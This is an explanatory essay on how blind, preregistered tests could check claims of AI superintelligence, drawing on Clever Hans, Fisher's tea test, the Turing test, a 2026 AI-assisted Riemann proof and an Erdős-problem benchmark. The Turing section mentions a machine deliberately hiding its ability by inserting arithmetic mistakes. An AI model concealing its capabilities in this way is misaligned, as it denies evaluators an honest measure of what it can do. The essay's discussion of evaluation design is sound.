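# Blind tests of a claimed superintelligence: whether they are possible and what they require

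## What a blind test is and what a claim of superintelligence says

A blind test is an experiment in which people who could sway the result do not know which condition they are dealing with. In drug trials, for example, neither patient nor doctor knows who is getting the drug and who is getting a dummy pill, so their hopes cannot affect the result. A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all intellectual domains. Some prominent people now say that such a system exists. Whether a blind test could bear on their claim depends on what blinding protects against and what the claim commits them to. An early blind test of a horse that was supposed to be intelligent illustrates what blinding protects against.

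### Clever Hans

In 1904 visitors to a courtyard in the north of Berlin could watch a horse called Hans do arithmetic. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, charged nothing. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time, and spelled words by tapping the row and column of each letter on a chart. Experienced teachers judged him to be at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Fraud was the obvious suspicion, but Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and in September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that it had found no tricks.

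The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran a series of experiments between 13 October and 29 November. He asked the horse questions whose answers nobody present knew, as he describes in *Clever Hans* (1911). He showed number cards that only Hans could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Each man knew only his own number, so only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst compared these trials with trials in which the questioner knew the answer.

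| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst alternated between the two conditions. When von Osten asked the questions, the horse tapped 14 times for a card showing 8 if von Osten could not see the card, and 8 times if he could. For a card showing 4, it tapped 8 times when he could not see the card and 4 times when he could. Because the conditions alternated, a tired or sulky horse would have failed in both.

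Von Osten thought Hans could tell when a questioner did not know the answer, and lost respect for him. The figures in the table cannot rule that out, since an ignorant questioner would get wrong answers on either account. To test it, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and asked for numbers that Pfungst himself knew. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. So Hans needed to see the questioner. Pfungst watched the questioners closely and found that they were signaling to Hans without knowing it. They bent their heads slightly forward after asking a question, and jerked them up a little when the taps reached the number they were waiting for. Once he understood these movements, Pfungst could use them to make Hans tap any number he liked.

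The Clever Hans case has all the parts of a blind test: a claim about what a non-human mind could do, a person who could influence the outcome, and a procedure that kept from him the one fact he needed to influence it. The questioners' honesty was not enough to prevent this influence, because they were helping Hans without meaning to. The procedure also failed when one person nearby knew the answer. When Pfungst asked for the weekday of various dates, Hans got 4 of 14 right, and the horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, turned out to know the weekday for those four. Hans failed on more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out either.

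### Fisher's eight cups of tea

Pfungst put the occasional correct answer, such as the 3 sums out of 31, down to luck. He was very probably right, but he couldn't calculate the odds, because a horse can tap any number and nobody knows how often it will hit a given one by accident. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) how to design a test so that the odds of succeeding by luck can be calculated from the design.

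Fisher's example was based on a real incident at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Muriel Bristol, who studied algae there, said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. In Fisher's version, the taster gets eight cups in random order, four with milk first and four with tea first. She knows there are four of each and has to pick out the four with milk first.

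Suppose she cannot taste any difference and has to guess. She can pick four of the eight cups in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 sequences. Each set of four cups appears in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of those sequences, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 different sets. Only one set is right, so her chance of a perfect score is 1/70, or about 1.4%.

A guesser is much more likely to find exactly three of the four milk-first cups than all four. There are 4 ways to choose three of the milk-first cups and 4 ways to choose one of the others, so 16 of the 70 possible sets contain exactly three. Adding the perfect set makes 17 out of 70, so a guesser finds three or more about 24% of the time. With eight cups, only a perfect score is good evidence that she can tell the difference.

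Fisher used the term "null hypothesis" for the assumption that the taster is guessing, and held that an experiment can disprove a null hypothesis but never establish it. A taster with a real but imperfect ability will often miss a cup. If she does, eight cups were too few to reveal her ability, and the miss does not show that she lacks it. Bristol herself reportedly got all eight right.

The 1/70 holds only if the order of the cups is random. Someone who arranges the cups by hand will fall into a pattern, such as alternation, and a taster who guesses the pattern can do well without tasting any difference. With a random order, all 70 arrangements are equally likely and no scheme of guessing beats any other. Randomisation also spreads the differences nobody thought about, such as a thicker cup, a stronger pour or a tongue that tires by the seventh sip, over both kinds of cup by chance. It does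 not help with a difference that always accompanies pouring the milk first. If every milk-first cup is cooler, the taster can identify them all by touch. A comparison of human and machine writing has the same weakness if everything the machine writes shares some habit of style.

### The four parties who can be blind

A blind test can withhold information from four parties: the subject, the judge, the experimenter and the analyst. In a hypothetical case that helps distinguish these roles, a company claims that its AI system, S, is superintelligent and agrees to a test in which judges compare its reports with those of human specialists.

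The subjects are S and the specialists. A specialist who knows that she is competing against a machine may work much harder than usual or give up early, and S may behave differently if its instructions show that this is a test. Pfungst faced this problem when he had observers time the questioners' head movements against the horse's taps. Von Osten would have stiffened if he had known that his movements were being timed, but he believed that the stopwatches were measuring the horse's pace.

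The judge decides how good a piece of work is. Judges who expect machine writing to be shallow or brilliant will find what they expect, and hiding the source guards against both biases. In the timing experiment, the observers were the judges. Pfungst made sure the questioner did not say his number aloud, so that the observers could not anticipate when the tapping should end.

The experimenter is whoever runs the sessions, which for Hans was the questioner. Staff who give S its tasks and know the answers can do everything von Osten did. They can also reword a question after a weak reply, rerun a failed attempt, or let a hint slip into an instruction, all in good faith. The remedy is to use staff who don't know the answers, or to have a fixed program give S the tasks.

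The horse experiments provide a good argument for blinding the analyst. Before he allowed large blinders, von Osten insisted on smaller ones, and the horse, Hans, kept trying to look around them. In 25 of 108 trials Hans certainly could not see the questioner, and he got 24% of those right. In another 39 nobody could be sure whether he could see, and he got 72% of those right. Pfungst kept the doubtful trials separate. Von Osten, using the same record of taps, counted them as trials without sight, which raises the score from 24% to about 53% and makes it look as though Hans hardly needed to see anyone. An analyst who has to sort the doubtful trials before learning which answers were correct cannot, even unconsciously, sort them to suit a theory.

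"Double-blind" usually means that two of these parties are blinded, but writers differ about which two, so it is safer to name them.

### Turing's imitation game

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a blind test for machines called the imitation game. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* describes a game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman and tries to find out which is which. All messages go through a teleprinter, so the interrogator can't judge by voice or appearance. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the place of one of the players. In the usual modern form, the Turing test, a judge chats by text with a machine and a person and says which is the person.

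The blinding in this test is sound, but the judge has to decide which player is human, so the machine does well by resembling one. A machine that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly would lose. Turing saw this, and wrote that a machine playing well would put deliberate mistakes into its arithmetic. A pass is therefore no evidence that a system is vastly superior rather than ordinary, since a superior system can pass only by hiding its superiority and an ordinary one can pass by being pleasant to talk to.

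The best-known recent result shows how different seeming human is from being capable. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two randomised experiments whose design and analysis were publicly registered before there were any results. Judges held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. They took GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a humanlike character. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B was taken for the human 56% of the time, not significantly more or less often than the people it was compared with. ELIZA, a keyword-matching program from the 1960s, reached 23%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 21%.

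Two equally convincing players would each score 50%, so GPT-4.5's 73% is superhuman in the sense that it seemed more human than the humans did. But the test does not measure intelligence, because it puts ELIZA, which understands nothing, level with GPT-4o, which could write working software. The character being played also mattered a great deal. *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (Bradley, 2026) reports that the two high scores came with instructions to play someone young, introverted and always online. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that judges in an earlier experiment decided mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%).

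Even as a finding about likeness, the 73% may not hold for chats much longer than five minutes. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) reports a version with no time limit in which only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Participants took more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin suspects that short sessions explain the earlier passes. The experiment used a GPT-4 model, though, so the two results do not strictly conflict.

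A test of superiority can hide the source of the work, as Turing's test does, but ask "Which of these is better?" Judges compare pairs of work, and the machine's win rate is the share of pairs in which they prefer its work. A win rate of 50% means that the judges see no overall difference in quality. Pretending to be less capable doesn't raise a machine's win rate.

### What the word superintelligence commits a claimant to

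Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all" the fields that people care about. "Virtually all" excludes a chess program that beats every human but can do nothing else, and "greatly" excludes a system that is only slightly better than the specialists. The relevant humans are the best in each field, because a system can know more chemistry than the average adult and still be a poor chemist.

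Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. In his example, one running at ten thousand times human speed would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, roughly as humans think better than other animals.

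The forms matter for testing because one result can fit all of them. If S beats a specialist who has a day for the task, S may have done a year's ordinary work in that day. Giving the specialist a year would close a gap that came from speed, and giving her a large team might close one that came from numbers. Only a lead that remains after she has extra time, extra people and better tools is evidence for the quality form. Someone who claims superintelligence without specifying the form leaves open which results would count against the claim.

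In the United States, "superintelligence" is now also used without any claim about ability. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that the order covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. The marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé objected that the term already had a specific meaning, and TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* quotes him giving Bostrom's definition word for word. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* describes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX switching to the new term on their autumn earnings calls. An executive who speaks of "our superintelligence" may therefore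 mean only "our AI", in which case there is no claim of superior ability to test.

On 22 November 2026, Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, an Anthropic mathematician had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) denies that the proof shows even human-level general intelligence, because it took months of expert human guidance. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, expects superintelligence soon but does not say it is here (Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence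 on humans*, 2026).

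## What a verified breakthrough shows without a blind test

Musk based his announcement on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If a machine can settle a question that defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years, a test in which judges compare its reports with a specialist's may seem like a formality. The proof is the best case so far for relying on achievements alone, because hardly anyone now doubts it is correct.

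### The proof and how others checked it

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, compared with about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked their distribution to a function called the zeta function, and guessed that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If he was right, the count of primes up to any number stays as close as possible to a known estimate. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a proof since 2000.

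On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and an archive of code rather than a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments so that a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive holds around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to guide a reader.

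Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. A proof can pass the kernel and still be worthless if it assumes something it ought to prove, if it proves a statement that only resembles the intended one, or if the kernel has a bug. Volunteers checked for all three problems. They listed the axioms behind the theorem and found only Lean's three standard ones. They confirmed that the statement matched the Riemann hypothesis as already defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and read the definitions by hand to make sure they had their usual mathematical meaning. To guard against bugs, they also ran independently written kernels. Rubinstein ran one of these at the University of Waterloo, and it found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind the results. In a joint statement on 21 November, quoted by Mint (2026), the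 Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

Four days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein checked this version with six kernels, and all six accepted it. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge had by then conceded both that his code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles" and that a much-repeated figure of 250,000 pages for a written version had been a joke.

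Mathematicians still lack an explanation. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others and proves none of them outright. In early December no journal had published a complete readable account, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Institute, whose rules require publication, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance, had not decided whether Alpöge could have the prize. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The mathematician Terence Tao said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Both men criticized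 the proof's value to mathematics without disputing that the theorem is true.

### What Musk, Wang and LeCun made of it

Musk treated the proof as sufficient evidence of superintelligence. El Cronista notes that he called it a feat of superintelligence the day before he declared that superintelligence had arrived. Wang argues, according to Business Today's account of his essay, that the hardest problems in nearly every major field are easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so the remaining obstacles to AI outperforming the best humans everywhere are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than intelligence. He points out that OpenAI's o3 model mastered a mathematics competition for teenagers in December 2024, and that AI came close to solving coding after researchers spent the next two years filling in the missing practical knowledge.

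Wang's argument assumes that intellectual problems lie on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system that can solve the hardest can solve the rest. But mathematics has an advantage that most fields lack. After OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by its model GPT-6 Astra in August, Marcus pointed out that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless synthetic practice, while cancer research and military strategy do not (eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* summarises his analysis). Being a great chemist or surgeon also depends heavily on know-how and experimentation. A system that proves the Riemann hypothesis may therefore still fall short of the best humans in many of the fields Wang lists.

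LeCun instead looked for things that machines do badly. In the reply that NDTV (2026) reproduces, he wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do untrained. These examples are weaker than they seem, because Bostrom's definition covers intellectual domains and physical dexterity is at best a borderline case. A failure at legal reasoning or at planning a research programme would count for much more. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A proof in number theory gives little evidence either way, so somebody has to test the other fields.

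### What a proof checker can and cannot settle

Establishing that the theorem is true does not require a blinded judge, because a kernel checks a proof's steps in the same way whoever wrote them and cannot pick up cues as Hans did. The volunteers knew that the code came from an Anthropic employee working with Claude, and some mathematicians resented the way he had released it, but no one's enthusiasm or resentment could change the kernel's output.

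The same holds for S, the system in the hypothetical case. If the company claims only that S has proved a certain theorem, a proof checker can verify the claim. If it claims that S writes better research reports than human specialists, people have to judge the reports, so the claim needs a blind test.

A kernel's verdict also doesn't show who had the ideas. The main evidence on that is Alpöge's note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge was adapting a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method depends on functions that have the same zero many times, and whole numbers offer no obvious counterpart to this. In its place, Alpöge and Claude used a long chain of transformations known as theta lifts. By his account, Alpöge was combining two ideas in a simplified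 setting and guided the work to the corresponding real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me". His example is that Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X.

Readers of the same four pages divide the credit differently. Maier reads Alpöge as crediting Claude with the chain itself, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude only with its length. Alpöge wrote that earlier ideas "led us" to the chain, which fits either reading. He also warned in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". His interests are mixed, since praising Claude helps his employer but reduces his own share of the credit.

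The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Finding out how much the mathematician matters would take an experiment in which the same model gets the same problem with other mathematicians and with none. In August, Alpöge had described something similar for the ten results by Astra. He said that Claude Fable, a publicly available model, had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. If that is right, those results did not depend much on expert steering. Repeating the exercise with the Riemann hypothesis gets harder with time, because the proof is public and future models may train on it.

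Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* describes an earlier attempt, in late July, when Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried over 600 lines of attack and failed. It succeeded with Alpöge in November, but this does not show that his involvement made the difference. On 6 October OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone, and Alpöge's own timeline of the work starts with an OpenAI announcement of that date. Anthropic may also have improved the model between the two attempts. Pfungst alternated his conditions so that he would not have to separate the effects of such changes afterwards.

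### The missing denominator

The public knows about the July failure because Claude made progress on a related problem during the attempt, and Anthropic published that progress. Without it, Anthropic probably would not have disclosed the failure. Tao described the general problem in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* and call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

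Suppose the company behind S announces that S has solved three open problems in chemistry. If S tried four, it is an extraordinary chemist. If it tried 300, it succeeds 1% of the time, and the company has mostly found out which problems happen to suit S. The announcement would read the same in both cases. Unless the company also reports how many problems S tried, outsiders cannot work out the success rate, which could be high or low.

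This worry is different from Fisher's concern about lucky guessing, because nobody produces a valid 76,000-line proof by luck. One verified proof is therefore enough to show that Alpöge and Claude together could prove this theorem. It doesn't show how well they would do on the next problem or how well Claude would do alone, and a claim about "virtually all" domains depends on that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, has a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic picked the Riemann hypothesis afterwards because it turned out to be easy. He says people had named the problem in advance, for three decades, as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Forecasters were also surprised, since a week before the announcement they still expected a proof around 2035. His answer doesn't show how many other famous problems the AI companies have attempted, or at what cost.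 Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* puts the number of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September in the hundreds, but nobody outside the companies has a matching count of failures. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* says the BBC reported estimates that the companies spend tens of millions of dollars on computing for problems of this kind.

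### The human record as a baseline

Someone who thinks the proof is enough evidence can argue that a human comparison already exists, and that it is longer than any experimenter could run. Many of the best mathematicians since 1859 worked on the Riemann hypothesis, for the last 26 years with a million dollars on offer, and none produced an accepted proof.

The record of failed attempts matters because it rules out the idea that any good mathematician could have done the job in a few months with the tools of the past. But as a comparison with Claude, it is almost entirely uncontrolled. Nobody counted the people who made a serious attempt or the hours they spent. Most of them worked before computers existed, and all but the most recent worked without the quasi-Riemann result. None is known to have had a computing budget like an AI company's. A fair comparison would be with what today's number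 theorists would achieve given the same literature, money and software, and the failures of 1900 or 1950 are weak evidence of that.

One human attempt may even have been close to success. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad, who had supervised his doctorate, considered it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was not ready to submit. Südthüringen's *Einen Tag nach Börsengang* reports that the two had planned to spend another year correcting the 940-page manuscript. Other mathematicians have not yet established whether the proof is correct.

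If it does, an unaided human could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude's contribution was speed. Alpöge's timeline runs 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November, or about a hundredth of Masullo's twelve years. In Bostrom's terms, that would point to a speed superintelligence at most. Even the factor of a hundred overstates Claude's speed, because Alpöge had been preparing for a long time. After he graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told an interviewer that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

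### FrontierMath Erdős, a test with a known denominator

In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a test that supplies much of what the Riemann proof leaves out. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and he counted 652 as still open. From these he chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human who settled it could publish the result in a high-level journal. An AI model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so this test needs no blinded judges either.

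The other conditions are controlled, as in an experiment. Every model gets the same 68 conjectures and one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and nobody guides it. Adamczewski and Bloom ran five models this way. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%), one at a cost of $218 and the other at $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

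Astra had also settled a third problem. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its spending at an older model's rates and let it spend almost twice the intended amount. With the extra money, Astra disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The true cost was $405, which was over the limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score, whereas a company announcing its best results would have led with it.

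They also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and reported them separately. Counting every attempt, Astra settled five conjectures.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
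| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra failed on the other 63 problems, so anyone who saw only these five rows might wrongly conclude that it can solve any Erdős problem. It made 172 attempts on 56 of those 63 without success, and the whole effort cost over $220,000. One attempt per problem is also a rough measure, since Astra failed on problems 548 and 571 in the table more often than it solved them.

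The 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem for which an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the 18-page version could cite.

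The figure also went out of date quickly. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, according to the list of solutions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 17 are not comparable with Astra's 2, because the list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, at any cost and after any number of failed attempts.

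Epoch AI also did not include a human comparison group. Mathematicians had worked on most of the 68 conjectures for decades, but the record of their attempts has the same gaps as the record on the Riemann hypothesis. To show that Astra surpasses the best mathematicians on these problems, Epoch AI would have had to give mathematicians the same list, with a fixed allowance of time, money and tools.

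## Stating the claim so that a test could refute it

Before anyone can compare a machine with a human group, someone has to write down what the machine is supposed to be able to do and which result would show that it can't. Public claims rarely include both. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he also thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, by contrast, have listed ten very different tasks and said that doing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. A system that did only five would fall short of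 their standard. Huang gave no such standard, so it is hard to say what result from Astra would show him to be wrong.

### What makes a claim refutable

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a theory belongs to science only if some possible observation would contradict it. One of his examples was Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted how far the sun bends starlight. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and a clearly different amount would have counted against the theory. But Popper complained that psychoanalysts could explain equally well why one man drowned a child and another died saving one, so no behaviour ever counted against their theories.

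The claim "S is superintelligent" is too vague for a test to refute. If S writes a poor legal brief, the company behind it can reply that the claim was never about law. So the company agrees to a narrower claim: in each of ten fields, S writes better research plans than teams of three specialists who have 40 working hours each. For every topic, judges compare S's plan with a team's plan without knowing which is which. The company predicts that they will prefer S's plan 75% of the time. S passes only if the test shows that its win rate exceeds 60% in every field.

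The bar is above 50% because the company claims a large superiority, and a system that won 52% of comparisons would be barely better than the specialists. The prediction is well above the bar because chance moves any measured rate up or down, so a system with a true rate of 61% would usually fail to show that it exceeds 60%.

Even so, 60% is a modest bar. In chess ratings, an expected score of 60% corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, which is common between two grandmasters, and 75% corresponds to about 190 points. Judges who often disagree with each other also pull the win rate towards 50%, so a large difference in quality may produce only a moderate rate.

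We would learn more from the narrower claim failing than from it succeeding. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense ought to beat three specialists with a working week each, so losing in most fields would be strong evidence that S is not one. Winning in all ten fields would show only that S writes better plans in those fields, which are far from "virtually all" intellectual domains. Losing in a single field would refute the company's written claim, which allows no exceptions, but it would be harder to interpret under Bostrom's definition, because "virtually all" allows some.

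### Blaming the prompt, the harness or the judges

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction from a theory, a scientist also has to make assumptions about the instruments and the circumstances, and if the prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be at fault. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found Uranus straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Some suspected that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers proposed another hidden planet, which they named Vulcan, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and the fault lay in Newton's theory. Astronomers could not have determined from the failed predictions alone whether the theory was wrong or a planet was missing from their calculations.

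Suppose S wins only 45% of its comparisons in chemistry. The company can blame a badly worded prompt, judges who missed the point of S's plans, or a faulty harness (the software that feeds a model the task, keeps its memory and runs its tools). Such complaints are sometimes right. AGI Society reports two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles: 62.7% with the standard harness, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The lower score was therefore not the limit of Astra's ability. The complaint about judges is even harder to dismiss, because a system far above human level might well produce plans that experts fail to appreciate.

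Logic can't rule out any of these excuses. But the two sides can agree before the test which excuses they will give up.

### Randi's negotiated protocol

The magician James Randi spent half a century negotiating agreements of this kind. In 1964 he offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove a paranormal ability, and by 1996 the prize had grown to $1 million. Psi Encyclopedia's *The One Million Dollar Paranormal Challenge* reports that, by his foundation's count, over 1,000 people applied, and that none had succeeded when the challenge ended in 2015.

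According to the James Randi Educational Foundation's *Application for Status of Claimant* (2011), the most important rule was that both sides had to agree in advance on the ability, the limits of the demonstration, and "what will constitute both a positive and a negative result". Applicants had to describe their claim in 250 words or less. The foundation could ask them for a non-binding demonstration under similar conditions, so that either side could spot a problem while it was still easy to fix. Once they had agreed on the protocol, everyone had to sign a new agreement to change it. An applicant who failed had to wait 12 months before trying again, and could apply only twice.

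Patricia Putt, who said she could describe strangers psychically, took the preliminary test in England in May 2009. She wrote a reading for each of ten women, and each woman then picked from all ten readings the one that fitted her best. *Putt's mulligan* (2009) reports that Putt and the foundation had agreed beforehand that five correct picks would be a success. If the readings were worthless and the women chose independently, each had a one in ten chance of picking her own, and five or more would do so about once in 600 tests. None of the women picked her own reading.

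Daily Grail, a website critical of Randi's challenge, called this a "good solid test" that if anything favoured Putt. Its writer still wondered what the volunteers thought about the paranormal, since a woman who disliked psychics might avoid choosing the reading that fitted her. This repeats the complaint about judges, and it may be a good reason to question volunteers before the next test, but Putt had agreed to the protocol, so the objection came too late to change her result.

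Randi boasted that his tests needed no judges. "Opinions simply don't count", he said in New Humanist's *They should have seen it coming*. The test of S can't quite do without judges, because someone has to decide which research plan is better. But the ten women in Putt's test also had to use their judgement, and the result still depended on a count. S's judges may disagree about chemistry, but once they have voted, anyone can compare the win rate with the agreed bar.

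The challenge had weaknesses that a test of S should avoid. To win, an applicant had to beat odds of about 1,000 to 1 in the preliminary test and about a million to 1 in the final one. Psi Encyclopedia objects that someone who beat odds of 800,000 to 1 in the final would have failed despite strong evidence of something interesting. Randi had good reason to set the threshold that high, because he needed to protect a million dollars from a lucky guess, but a higher threshold makes a failure less informative. The threshold for S must be one that a greatly superior system would meet.

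Negotiations can also end without a test. In 1998 Dick Bierman of the University of Amsterdam worked out a year-long experiment with Randi, who said he had to show it to his scientific board. By Bierman's account, "basically that was the end of it". A company that wants to avoid a test could prolong negotiations indefinitely, so the talks with S's makers need a deadline, after which both sides publish their last offers.

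The protocol can then address each of the three excuses. The company chooses the prompt and the harness, tries them on practice topics and approves them. It also sees the judges' qualifications and some of their practice verdicts, and raises any objection before the test starts. If it believes that experts can't recognise S's best plans, it says so at this stage and proposes another way of scoring them.

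### Preregistration and adversarial collaboration

Preregistration is a public, dated record of the claim, design and analysis, made before any results exist. It does much more than a private contract to prevent the company from running the test five times and announcing the best result. Jones and Bergen preregistered their Turing tests. Outsiders can ask what happened to a registered test whose results never appeared, and can see whether anybody changed the rules afterwards. Suppose S wins 70% of comparisons in eight fields and 50% in the other two. The company could present the 66% average as clearing the 60% bar, even though S failed under the registered rule.

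Critics may still think that the company registered an easy test. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the test together, commit themselves to predictions and usually appoint an arbiter. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig published one in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They disagreed about an error in which many people read a description of a woman called Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought that the word "and" was misleading people, and he predicted that either of two rewordings would eliminate the error. Kahneman agreed about one but expected the error to persist with the other. It persisted with both, so both of Hertwig's predictions and one of Kahneman's were wrong.

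The same procedure would require S's critics to say what would change their minds. A critic who would dismiss any result in S's favour holds a view that, like Huang's, no test could refute. Aliman and Kester, in *Science in the Age of Algorithmic Chrysopoeia?*, recommend "semi-adversarial" collaboration between believers and sceptics, even though they consider a superintelligent algorithm impossible.

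### Silly mistakes and "strange intelligence"

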